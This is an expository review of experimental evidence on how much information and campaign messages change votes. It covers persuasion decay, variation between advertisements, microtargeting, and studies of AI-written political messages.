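Kalla and Broockman argue that American voters have little left to learn about a candidate once they know the candidate's party. Voters can infer much less from a party label where parties are new, short-lived or hard to tell apart. They may also lack basic facts about public services. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) cite a survey in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, in which 80 percent of parents with children in primary school did not know how the school had done in the latest national examinations.

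If party labels are the main obstacle to persuasion, facts about an incumbent should change more votes in developing democracies than in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because voters there can use other shortcuts, such as a candidate's ethnic group or home region.

### Six experiments with one design

Evidence in Governance and Politics, a network of researchers, organised the main test and called it Metaketa I, after the Basque word for accumulation. Seven teams agreed on a common design and registered their joint analysis before seeing any data. They also promised to publish the results whatever they were. Six teams completed their experiments, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

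In the two months before an election, each team privately gave randomly chosen voters accurate, non-partisan information about an incumbent, using leaflets, text messages or videos. The team in Benin described legislators' work in the National Assembly, and the team in Burkina Faso described the quality of public services. The teams in Brazil and Mexico, and one of the two in Uganda, told voters about irregularities in local government spending. The other team in Uganda described candidates' experience and policies.

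The same fact can be good news to one voter and bad news to another, so most teams first asked voters what they believed. If a legislator attended more sessions than a voter had thought, the team counted this as good news. Voters had much to learn, since the correlation between their beliefs and politicians' actual performance was only 0.05.

The pooled data contain 24,007 observations from post-election surveys. Good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.62 percentage points (interval −1.95 to 3.19). Bad news also raised it, by an estimated 0.36 points (interval −2.80 to 3.51), although it was expected to lower it. No single experiment found a significant effect on vote choice.

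Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Analysis*, report that good news had almost no effect on turnout. Bad news raised it by about two percentage points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers analysed the data in 18,886 ways, the effect of bad news on turnout was statistically significant in about 10 percent of them, while the effects of good and bad news on vote choice were each significant in fewer than 1 percent. Bad news may bring a few of the incumbent's opponents to the polls, but the evidence is weak.

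Local political opposition stopped the seventh experiment, in India. Its absence probably matters little, because the overall average would have been significant only if good news had produced a gain of at least 17 points there.

The intervals are much wider than the one for American general elections. Good news could have gained incumbents three points, about the average effect of campaign contact on American ballot measures. Metaketa I therefore cannot rule out that information matters more in these countries than in the United States. It does show that voters with weak party ties are not easily swayed by a leaflet or a text message.

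The votes in these data are also self-reported, which adds noise. But if one in ten respondents misreported their vote at random, a true effect of three points would still appear as 2.4, so random misreporting would not hide a large effect.

### Corruption audits in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It posted the main findings online and gave them to the media. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan compared mayors whose audits were released before the 2004 elections with mayors whose audits found as much corruption but were released afterwards.

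Among the 373 mayors who could run again, an audit before the election lowered the chance of re-election by an average of 3.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect seemed to depend on what the auditors found. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, an audit that found two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, and one that found three lowered it by almost 14, from a base of 43 percent. In municipalities with a local radio station, an audit that found two violations lowered it by 11 points, and a clean audit raised it by 17.

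These figures are chances of winning, not shares of the vote. Each extra violation reduced the mayor's margin of victory by an estimated 3.4 points, or 1.7 points of vote share if all the lost votes went to the main rival.

The evidence is fairly fragile. The preferred estimate, which leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations, is significant only at the 10 percent level. Including them reduces the estimated effect of each violation from 7.0 points to 3.8, and the effect is no longer significant. The lottery also did not determine which municipalities were corrupt or had a radio station, although Ferraz and Finan got similar results after allowing for many other differences between municipalities.

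Rival politicians helped spread the findings. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger showed them on a large screen downtown and beat the mayor by 200 votes. The estimates therefore include the effects of whatever opponents did with the audits, whereas the Metaketa experiments mostly measured the effect of information that voters received individually.

### Promises in Benin

In *Clientelism and Voting Behavior*, Wantchekon (2003) varied what candidates promised rather than what voters knew about their records. Before Benin's March 2001 presidential election, he persuaded four candidates' parties to change their campaigns in eight districts they dominated. In one village in each district, campaign workers promised government jobs and local projects and stressed the candidate's ties to the area and its main ethnic group. In another, they promised national reforms in areas such as education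 and health care. The remaining villages heard the usual mixture of both.

The candidates won an average of 84 percent of the vote in the villages that heard about jobs and local projects, 69 percent in those that heard about national reforms, and 74 percent in the rest, which had an ordinary campaign. Candidates did better with promises of local benefits than with promises of reform in all eight districts. The average gap was about 16 points before rounding, but with only eight pairs of villages, the interval is very wide, from about 1 to 31 points. The advantage of local promises over an ordinary campaign is even less certain, because its interval includes zero.

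At least 86 percent of the residents of each village belonged to a single ethnic group, yet the candidates' share of the vote still varied with the message, so ethnic loyalty alone did not determine how people voted in these districts. Men and women also responded differently. In a survey of the villages that heard about national reforms, 96 percent of women but only 66 percent of men voted for the two nationally known candidates. Wantchekon had suggested beforehand that promises of government jobs would appeal less to women, because men held most of those jobs.

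This was a much stronger intervention than a leaflet. Campaign workers visited the villages every week for three months, met local leaders and held public meetings. They also offered voters local benefits, so the experiment is better evidence about the appeal of those benefits than about the effect of factual information.

### When much of the town hears the news

A Mexican experiment tested whether information works better when more people receive it. Before the 2018 municipal elections, a non-profit ran 26-second Facebook advertisements about what federal auditors had found in each municipality's accounts. For *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have the advertisements target none, 20 percent or 80 percent of the electorate, and randomly chose which areas within each municipality to target.

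Incumbent parties with clean or nearly clean audits gained 6 to 7 percentage points in the targeted areas, but the gain depended heavily on how many other people the campaign targeted.

| Gain for parties with good audits (percentage points of vote share) | 20% of electorate targeted | 80% of electorate targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted areas | 2 to 3 | 7 to 8 |
| Other areas of the same municipality | Close to 0 | Almost as large as in targeted areas |

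Parties with bad audits did not lose a significant share of the vote.

The gains are surprisingly large given that only about 15 percent of targeted adults watched even three seconds of an advertisement. If nobody else had changed their vote, more than four in ten of those viewers would have had to switch to produce them. Either viewers passed the news on to many other people or the estimate is too high. Enríquez and colleagues favour the first explanation, and they found larger effects in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends. They found no sign that politicians or news outlets had reacted to the advertisements.

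Other evidence on broadcast media is consistent with this. Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020), in *Publicizing Malfeasance*, estimate that each additional local broadcast station in Mexico increased voters' punishment of bad audits, or their reward for clean ones, by up to one percentage point. A review by the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2019) finds consistently weak effects when voters receive information privately and larger effects when they receive it through the media.

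In a rural Benin experiment, by contrast, information about incumbents' performance did not have a stronger effect when it reached more people, according to Enríquez and colleagues. But the campaign reached only 4.5 percent of people even where its coverage was densest, so the result is weak evidence about campaigns that reach most of a town.

### Why private information usually failed

Some voters did not take the information in. Dunning and colleagues found that voters' knowledge of the facts the teams provided improved only modestly, and that understanding varied widely between countries. The information also had no detectable effect on what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort. Dunning and colleagues consider this the most plausible reason that votes did not change.

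True news about corruption can leave a vote unchanged if the voter already expected it. Suppose a voter thinks there is an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that a mayor seeking re-election is corrupt. An audit then finds money missing. Suppose auditors find this with 90 percent of corrupt mayors and 30 percent of honest ones, whose staff sometimes lose receipts. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief from evidence, the voter multiplies the odds by 90/30, or 3, to get 12 to 1, a 92 percent chance.

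The voter thinks the challenger is also 80 percent likely to be corrupt, but he likes Ortiz because she built a clinic. Suppose he gives her 2 points for the clinic and would take 10 points off a candidate who was certainly corrupt. The audit lowers Ortiz's score by only 1.2 points, so she keeps his vote. A more trusting voter might have started out thinking each candidate was 20 percent likely to be corrupt. The same audit would raise his estimate for Ortiz to 43 percent and lower her score by 2.3 points, so he would switch.

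A clean audit would change the cynical voter's opinion much more. Only 10 percent of corrupt mayors get one, compared with 70 percent of honest mayors, so his estimate of the chance that Ortiz is corrupt would fall from 80 to 36 percent, and Ortiz would gain 4.4 points. This may be why good audits won votes in the Mexican Facebook experiment while bad ones lost few.

Larreguy, Marshall and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern when they delivered leaflets about audits in 678 Mexican precincts before the 2015 elections. Auditors had found that municipalities misspent an average of 21 percent of a fund for the poor. The leaflets still raised the incumbent party's vote share by about two points, mainly where voters had expected the worst or auditors had found little wrong. Unsurprising reports lowered turnout by about one point, while extremely good or bad ones raised it by about half a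 point.

This was Mexico's part of Metaketa I, which estimated vote choice from surveys. The survey estimate for good news in Mexico was negative but not significant. Dunning and colleagues note that the Mexican team trusts the official precinct results more, because the survey's secret-ballot method confused many voters. However, the team had no pre-election survey, so it had to infer voters' original beliefs from the control group's answers after the election.

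Across all six experiments, information did not have a larger effect when it differed more from what voters had believed, although the teams measured many of these differences only in rough categories. Voters may have learned that a legislator attended few sessions without thinking that attendance mattered much. The Benin team found that information worked better when it also explained why the legislator's duties were important.

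Distrust of the source is a less well-supported explanation. Information was no more effective among voters who found its source credible, although the researchers had not planned this test in advance.

There is better evidence that voters respond more when they know others have heard the same news. In three of the experiments, the teams also presented the information in public. Good news then had a large, significant effect on votes, but bad news did not. Most of the good-news effect came from one experiment. The Facebook results also fit this explanation, but they can't show whether people coordinated their votes or heard the news from friends.

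Politicians sometimes tried to discredit or suppress bad news, but this cannot be the main reason the effects were so small, because they were also close to zero where researchers found no such response. The pooled results also did not differ by whether voters shared the incumbent's ethnic group or party or had received favours. Wantchekon's results are compatible with these findings, because a voter may care a great deal about local benefits, but a leaflet about attendance or spending does not change which candidate is offering them.

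### News about who can win

Information can also change votes without changing voters' opinions of the candidates. Peru's 2026 presidential election offered an unusual test because late deliveries of voting materials forced 13 polling centres in Lima, with 55,261 registered voters, to open a day late. By the time they opened, polling companies had published election-night estimates showing Keiko Fujimori first and several candidates close together in the race for the second runoff spot.

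Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026), in *Information and voting*, compared these centres with similar ones that had voted on time. Among registered voters, support at the late centres was 11.2 percentage points higher for Jorge Nieto and 3.9 points higher for Rafael López Aliaga. Combined support for the smallest candidates was 9.9 points lower, which suggests that their supporters switched to candidates with a better chance. Votes for the legislature shifted in the same directions but by less.

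The researchers matched the centres instead of assigning them randomly, and abstention was 5.8 points higher at the late ones, so part of the difference may reflect who came back to vote. The polls alone also don't explain every change. Ricardo Belmont lost support although he was close to second place in both, perhaps because of news reports about his health. Still, a gain of 11 points overnight is far larger than any effect in Metaketa I. Peruvians had weak party ties and many candidates to choose from, and they learned directly from the news which votes were likely to be wasted.

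## How long does persuasion last, and does it add up?

Most of a campaign message's effect on voters' preferences disappears within days or weeks. Changes of opinion on less partisan issues can last longer. Repeated messages may still achieve much more than a single message, depending on how much of each message's effect remains when voters receive the next one. Almost no experiment has been large enough to test this directly.

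### Early contact and late contact

To measure whether timing matters, a study has to test the same kind of message early and late in a campaign, and survey the early recipients a second time. Kalla and Broockman found two earlier studies that did this and compared them with two of their own, one of which did not include a test late in the campaign.

Doherty and Adler (2014), in *Campaign mailers can affect voter attitudes*, describe experiments in three close state senate races in Colorado in 2012. In mid-August, they sent some independent voters a mailer praising the Republican candidate, others one attacking the Democrat, and a control group nothing. The positive mailer raised the share who recognised the Republican's name from about 17 to 26 percent and slightly improved the candidate's ratings. A second experiment in mid-October found no significant effect on either. By then, more than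 80 percent of voters recalled receiving political mail in the past week, whether or not the researchers had sent them any.

For the television study, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011), researchers randomly varied when Texas governor Rick Perry's January 2006 ads began in 18 media markets and how often they ran. They interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* reports that Perry's standing rose by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the ads ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points.

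Kalla and Broockman's own studies tested Working America's canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race and in a 2015 special election for Washington's state legislature. The table gives their estimates for all four studies in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The Colorado figures come from ratings of the candidates, not vote choice.

| Study | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
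|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, Colorado | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | −0.7 (−4.8 to 3.4) | 1.6 (−2.7 to 5.9) |
| Television, Texas | 5.4 (2.1 to 8.7) | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.5) | 1.2 (−2.3 to 4.7) |
| Canvassing, Ohio | 5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | −0.1 (−5.9 to 5.7) | −0.8 (−4.8 to 3.2) |
| Canvassing, Washington | 5.8 (1.1 to 10.5) | 1.9 (−4.8 to 8.6) | Not tested |

The evidence that early effects fade is fairly good. Across the four studies, effects fell by a pooled average of about 4.8 points, with an interval from roughly 2 to 7.5. But all four found a significant effect at first, and selecting such studies exaggerates the fall because some of the high early estimates are high by chance. Early contact also doesn't always work. Working America's Ohio canvass in early June 2016 had little effect on the Senate race, and its August canvass had little effect on the presidential race.

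The evidence is weaker that the same contact fails when repeated late in the campaign. In Colorado, the October mailer could have worked as well as the August one, because the interval for the late estimate includes 3.0. Kalla and Broockman report a statistically significant difference between early and late contact in Ohio, but their late estimate there does not come from a randomised experiment.

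Effects can also fade without anyone forgetting the message. Doherty and Adler suspect that interested voters in the control group had learned the candidates' names by October anyway, which would have closed the gap with voters who received the message.

### How fast the effect of advertising fades

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how quickly the effects of advertising fade by matching surveys to advertising records. For the 2000 presidential race, they compared about 12,000 people's preferences with the advertising in their area on the day of the interview and the 42 days before it. Per viewing, advertisements from the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as earlier ones. Advertising had no clear effect on people who watched no television news, which suggests that the measured effect came from advertising rather than other campaign activity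 in the same places.

Researchers estimate that a presidential advertisement's effect loses half its strength in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, this half-life was one or two days. These estimates depend heavily on the curve they fitted to the data. For the presidential race, one curve gives a half-life of two days and another gives eleven. The best-fitting curves fall steeply and then flatten out, with between 5 and 10 percent of the effect remaining after six weeks.

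Hill and his colleagues explain this shape by arguing that people form opinions in two ways. Most people judge a candidate by whatever comes to mind when someone asks, so an advertisement influences them only while they remember it. A few people update an overall impression with each message, and that impression lasts after they forget the message. Gerber and colleagues also conclude that the Texas advertisements mostly brought certain thoughts to mind for a while.

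Short-lived effects can still change votes if the message arrives just before the election. In county results from 2000, advertisements from the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect, per viewing, as those from the previous six weeks. This result and Kalla and Broockman's finding that late contact fails can both be right, because the effects are small. In the last week of the campaign, people in battleground markets saw an average of 25 advertisements a day for George W. Bush and 20 for Al Gore, a difference of 35 over the week. Hill and colleagues estimate that this advantage gained Bush 0.64 percentage points of vote share. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for later elections implies that the same advantage would gain about 0.4 points. The late experiments in the table could not have detected an effect of either size.

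Rapid decay also limits what early campaign spending can achieve. Hill and colleagues write that votes in races below the presidency can be "rented" but not bought. They cite Meg Whitman, who outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million in California's 2010 race for governor. She spent most of her money on summer advertising, lost her lead once Brown began to spend, and was soundly beaten. This is weak evidence, since it is only one race and she might have lost anyway.

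### Slower decay on less partisan issues

Changes in policy opinions can last longer than a campaign message's effect on votes. Baum and colleagues ran three experiments on issues that have supporters and opponents in both parties, surveying the same people weekly.

The first experiment, in 2017, was about legalising marijuana. Respondents read an article against it from Fox News, an article for it from MSNBC, or an article about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinion 0.14 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The effect was about the same a week later and 0.22 a week after that. The MSNBC article had no significant effect. In the second week, the respondents in this comparison chose another article to read, so the later figures don't cleanly measure how long the first article's effect lasted.

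The other two experiments, in 2021, avoided this problem by showing material only once. Respondents saw arguments for or against breaking up large technology companies and then picked, from a list of nine, the companies they would break up. An MSNBC video raised the average number picked by 0.49, and the effect shrank to 0.23 a week later. A Fox video lowered the average by 0.31, and the effect shrank to 0.11 a week later, which could be due to chance. When respondents read articles instead, the MSNBC effect lasted the week but the Fox effect disappeared. Only 38 percent of people in the article experiment and 54 percent in the video experiment returned for the second survey.

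In the video experiment, 47 percent of the MSNBC effect and 37 percent of the Fox effect remained after a week. If decay was steady, the half-lives were about six days and five days. Advertising effects in the 2000 presidential campaign had a half-life of four days, which would leave 30 percent after a week. An effect that is still measurable after a week may therefore be fading almost as fast as the effect of an advertisement.

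Although campaign persuasion usually fades quickly, newspaper opinion pieces have had longer-lasting effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that such articles moved views on their subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month. Baum and colleagues say these effects shrank by about half in ten days and changed little after that. The effects of the canvassing conversations that reduced prejudice also lasted for months.

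### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Suppose each exposure to a message adds e percentage points to a candidate's support, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next exposure. The total is e after one exposure, e + er after two, and e + er + er² after three. If the exposures continue, the total levels off at

e / (1 − r)

At that level, each new exposure only replaces what has faded since the last one.

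Suppose an advertisement for Ortiz adds 0.1 points each time a voter sees it. If the effect has a half-life of four days, 84 percent of it survives until the next day, so the total effect of seeing the ad daily levels off at 0.1 / (1 − 0.84), or about 0.6 points. Slower decay would make the total much larger.

| Half-life of the effect | Total from weekly exposure (percentage points) | Total from daily exposure (percentage points) |
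|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 days | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 30 days | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| 90 days | 1.9 | 13.0 |

The total takes one half-life to reach half its final level. With a 90-day half-life, Ortiz would gain 6.5 points from three months of daily advertising. If she then stopped, she would lose half that gain over the next three months.

Real effects probably have a part that fades quickly and a part that lasts, as the advertising data suggest. Suppose nine-tenths of the 0.1-point effect has a half-life of one day and the rest has a half-life of 90 days. With daily exposure, the fast-fading part levels off at 0.2 points and the lasting part at 1.3, for a total of 1.5. If researchers showed the advertisement once and surveyed people two weeks later, less than 0.01 points would remain. They would reasonably report that the effect had disappeared, although the part they could not detect would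 make up most of the long-run total.

The formula probably overstates the total effect of many exposures, because it gives the hundredth the same effect as the first. People who have already heard an argument have less to learn from it, and a campaign eventually runs out of voters who are open to persuasion. The formula also leaves out the opponent, whose daily advertising could cancel some or all of the gain.

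### Why accumulation is so hard to test

A direct test of whether persuasion adds up has to compare people who receive a message twice with people who receive it once. Baum and colleagues tried this in their marijuana experiment, assigning 1,194 people an article in both of the first two weeks. But there were three kinds of article each week, which split these people among nine combinations of at most 148 people each. The estimated effect of two Fox articles ranged from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, so two articles might have worked far better than one or might have backfired.

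The researchers then calculated how many people a proper test would need. They assumed that one Fox article has the effect they had measured and that a second adds as much as the first. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, an experiment with all nine combinations would need 33,083 people. Dropping MSNBC and keeping only three groups (no Fox articles, one, or two) would reduce this to 11,028.

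Even these numbers are optimistic, because a second article probably adds less than the first. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample, so if the second article added half as much, the three-group experiment would need about 44,000 people. Testing a third or tenth exposure would be harder still. A few smaller studies have tested repeated exposure to news stories and editorials, with results that Baum and colleagues describe as mixed. One found that a second exposure added something, but less than the first, and another found that it added nothing.

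### One more message or the whole campaign

Most field experiments add only one contact, which in the Ortiz example is worth 0.1 points. Her whole advertising campaign might be worth 0.6 points or 4.4, depending on the half-life, and the experiment would give the same result in both cases.

The strongest evidence that repeated messages add up comes from Hill and colleagues' advertising data. They used their estimates to simulate a presidential race in which voters see two advertisements a day for one candidate and one a day for the other. After six weeks, the first candidate gains 2.9 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.7 to 5.1. About half of the gain comes from the last week. In races for lower offices, the gain is 2.6 points, and nearly all of it comes from the last week.

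These totals apply to light advertising. The statistical model assumes that each extra advertisement has less effect than the last, which is why Bush's 35 extra viewings gained him only 0.64 points in a market already full of advertising. Hill and colleagues also used surveys and election returns rather than a randomized experiment, so some of the estimated effect may come from other campaigning that rose and fell with the advertising.

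Repeated mail may also have worked in the 2006 race for Kansas attorney general, where an organisation sent selected households six pieces of mail attacking the incumbent. Gerber, Kessler and Meredith estimate in *The Persuasive Effects of Direct Mail* that a ten-percentage-point increase in the mail sent to a precinct raised the challenger's vote share by about three points. If that means mail to ten more households in every hundred, almost a third of the voters in those households would have had to switch, which is hard to believe. Kalla and Broockman put the effect on people who received the mail at 13.8 points, with an interval from about −22 to 49, so the study is weak evidence either way.

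Some experiments with many messages over time suggest that their combined effect is small. Perry's advertising ran for up to three weeks and had no measurable effect a week later, and Acronym's eight months of advertising did not clearly change average turnout. The best test is the experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook for six weeks, because it measured the effect of removing all of them instead of adding one more message. The interval for the advertisements' effect on vote share ran from −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

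With a half-life of four days, practically all the earlier effect would fade within six weeks, so the Facebook experiment would have measured nearly the full total from that source. The experiment is a much weaker test of effects that last for months, because with a half-life of 90 days, only 28 percent of the earlier effect would have faded by election day. In the example where a tenth of each effect lasts, removing the advertisements for six weeks would take away about 0.5 of Ortiz's 1.5 points, which is well within the experiment's interval. The experiment therefore does not rule out slow accumulation over years of daily contact, whether with a television channel or a chatbot.

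## Do small effects of human messages prove a ceiling?

Small average effects do not prove that no message could change many votes, because campaign experiments test ordinary messages, not the best possible one. The evidence does suggest that the best of a thousand ordinary advertisements would have only two or three times the effect of an average one. But it is much weaker evidence about persuaders that work differently, such as an AI system that talks with each voter for as long as the voter likes.

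### From an average to a maximum

Some people infer from results like Kalla and Broockman's near-zero average that no message could change many votes in a general election, whoever or whatever wrote it. That conclusion needs three more assumptions:

- Messages differ little in their effects, so the best one is not much better than the average.
- The messages that campaigns have tried are a fair sample of all the messages anyone could send.
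- A new persuader would face the same conditions, making one brief contact with voters who have already heard months of campaigning.

Differences between messages matter even when the average effect is small. Suppose 1,000 possible messages for Ortiz gain her an average of 0.1 percentage points. Every message might gain 0.1 points, or ten might gain 10 points each and the other 990 nothing. A campaign that picked messages at random would get the same average result either way, but in the second case, a campaign that found and used one of the ten strong messages would win almost any close race.

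The field experiments can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Their results varied about as much as they would by chance, but many were too imprecise to detect differences of a point or two. Survey experiments are better suited because researchers can test hundreds of messages on very large samples.

### How much advertisements differ

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 video advertisements that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns tested on about 500,000 people during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The campaigns hired a technology company, Swayable, to run these tests in 146 survey experiments. Swayable gave the researchers every experiment that tested videos for or against a candidate, so no campaign could hide disappointing results.

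Respondents watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, such as one about smoking. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate on a scale from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 100. The effects are therefore in points on the 100-point scale, but they were similar when the researchers converted the ratings into votes.

Estimates for 617 advertisements would differ by chance even if every advertisement worked equally well. The researchers therefore calculated how much variation chance would produce and attributed the rest to real differences. For example, if the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.46, then the standard deviation of the true effects is √(1.5² − 1.46²), or about 0.34 points.

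| Contests | Average effect of one advertisement (95% confidence interval) | Standard deviation of the true effects (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 races | 2.27 (1.60 to 2.94) | 1.42 (0.90 to 1.99) |
| 2020 races below the presidency | 1.18 (0.86 to 1.51) | 0.47 (0.00 to 0.85) |
| 2020 presidential race | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) |

The differences between advertisements are large relative to the average effect but small in absolute terms. If the effects in the presidential race follow a bell curve, an advertisement at the 95th percentile gains 1.4 points and one at the 5th gains 0.3. The first is nearly five times as effective, but the gap is only 1.1 points. These figures help explain why *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) concludes from similar experiments that average effects are minimal, yet one message may be many times more effective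 than another.

The 2016 survey experiments by Coppock and his colleagues left room for much larger differences, because they estimated the standard deviation imprecisely, at 2 points. The newer estimate for a presidential race is far more precise, and the upper end of its interval is 0.5 points.

Hewitt and his colleagues also tried to find out what the better advertisements had in common. Research assistants coded about 30 features, including tone, emotion, production quality and who was speaking. Hardly any predicted success consistently across sets of elections. "Pushy" advertisements, which told viewers bluntly what to think, raised candidates' favourability more in both sets of 2020 races, but they had no consistent advantage in winning votes.

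### Campaigns can't tell which messages work

Campaigns can't reliably recognise their best messages, so field experiments may not measure anything close to the best that people can write. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) reported this finding in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

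Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how well the messages would work, but after allowing for this, the professionals had no meaningful advantage. Even highly experienced professionals and those who considered themselves experts on the issue did no better. Stafford notes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the professionals also disagreed with one another, so they did not share a theory of what works, even a mistaken one.

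This could mean that success in persuasion is mostly luck, in which case an AI system would have little to learn. But Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which researchers tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart. The advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better the second time, so at least some of the differences between them are stable. Professionals may fail to predict these differences because they seldom find out how well their messages worked, and a forecaster with much more feedback might do better.

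Campaigns can already gain a lot by testing their advertisements instead of guessing. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a US Senate campaign with $5 million to spend and assumed that ordinary advertising costs $200 per vote. Without testing, the campaign gains 25,000 votes. If it spends roughly a tenth of its budget on tests, which is the best share, it gains about 15,000 more. The researchers also assumed that an advertisement twice as effective as another in a survey is twice as effective on television, but they know of no study that has checked this.

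### The best of a thousand messages

The table of advertising effects can be used to estimate how much better a campaign could do by choosing from many more advertisements of the same kind. Let μ be the average effect and σ the standard deviation of the true effects. If the effects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of n advertisements has an expected effect of

μ + z × σ

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the largest of n random draws exceeds the average. It grows slowly, from about 1.5 for 10 draws to 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

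| Advertisements to choose from | Expected effect of the best, 2018 races | Expected effect of the best, 2020 presidential race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

The best of 1,000 presidential advertisements would gain 2.0 points among people who had just watched it, 2.3 times the average advertisement's gain. If the same multiple applied to the average effect of 0.13 points in Kalla and Broockman's earlier field experiments, a campaign would gain one vote for every 330 people it contacted instead of one for every 800. The best of a million advertisements would gain only half a point more in the survey than the best of a thousand.

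A campaign would also have to find the best advertisement. Suppose it tests all 1,000 and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The winner will appear to gain about 4.3 points, but its true effect will average only 1.2, because most of the apparent gain will be luck. With nine times as many respondents, the winner's true effect would average 1.6. An AI system that only wrote more advertisements of the familiar kind would therefore improve modestly on human campaigns, and only with a great deal of testing.

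These figures are not a ceiling on persuasion, because they come from campaign videos professionally produced for one side of American politics in 2018 and 2020. A different method can have a different average effect. In Broockman and Kalla's conversations about immigration, personal stories worked where arguments alone had failed. A researcher who tested a thousand scripts containing only arguments might have found that even the best had very little effect, and so badly underestimated the effect canvassers could have with stories.

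The calculation also assumes that the bell curve holds for very rare messages, and 617 advertisements are too few to confirm that. If one advertisement in 10,000 gained 10 points, a collection of 617 would have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9999^617).

### Matching messages to people

A campaign might beat the best single message by sending different messages to different people. Suppose one advertisement for Ortiz gains 3 points among younger voters and 1 point among older ones, and another gains 1 and 3. If the two groups are the same size, either advertisement alone gains 2 points overall, but showing each group the one that works better on it gains 3. If the same advertisement works best on both groups, targeting adds nothing.

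Microtargeting takes this further by tailoring messages to many personal characteristics at once. It became notorious after the 2016 American election, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News, describes experiments by Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) that tested how much targeting adds.

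The first stage covered two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. More than 23,000 people either watched one of many advertisements for one of the policies or read basic information about it. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which people. In the second stage, they showed more than 5,000 new participants the best advertisement overall, one picked at random, or one the model chose using one to four personal characteristics.

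Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, was 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding more characteristics brought no further gain. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a different kind of campaign. Targeting can therefore help, but a very detailed profile seems to add little.

Tests in which AI wrote the messages mostly had similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages using people's political and demographic details. These messages persuaded people, but no more than GPT-4's best message for a general audience. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for customised messages over one generic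 message.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports a more favourable result for advertisements matched to people's personalities. The researchers calculated that perfect matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement's persuasiveness above the midpoint of the scale, so the figure does not show that 2,500 more people would change their minds. Stafford reworked data on personality-matched advertisements and found that the choice of advertisement mattered much more than whether it matched the person's personality.

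The simplest explanation for these weak results is that people respond similarly to the same argument. If an argument moves Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, as Coppock's research on persuasion "in parallel" suggests, then knowing someone's party would give any persuader, however intelligent, little help in choosing an argument.

But the experiments mostly tested targeting by broad traits such as age, party and personality. Two people with identical profiles may have different reasons for their views. When announcing Hackenburg and Margetts's results, the University of Oxford (2024) also noted that the leading models of the time could not always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups, so GPT-4 may have tailored its messages badly. The Oregon mailing about abortion rights used a method that seems more promising, because the campaign chose its audience by asking voters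 about their views. A persuader that could ask every voter such questions might gain more from targeting than one that knew only their age and party.

### The case for a hard ceiling

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives an evolutionary reason to expect a ceiling on persuasion. Communication can last only if listeners benefit as well as speakers. If our ancestors had believed whatever others told them, liars would have exploited them until listening did them more harm than good. Mercier argues that people therefore evolved to check claims against what they already believe, weigh the reasons given, and remember who has been reliable. In his view, propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they were already inclined to accept.

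Sceptics of AI disinformation add that people are especially hard to persuade about politics. Voters distrust strangers with an agenda, choose much of what they read, and soon drop a surprising claim if no source they trust confirms it. An AI system could write a better message, but it would still face all these obstacles.

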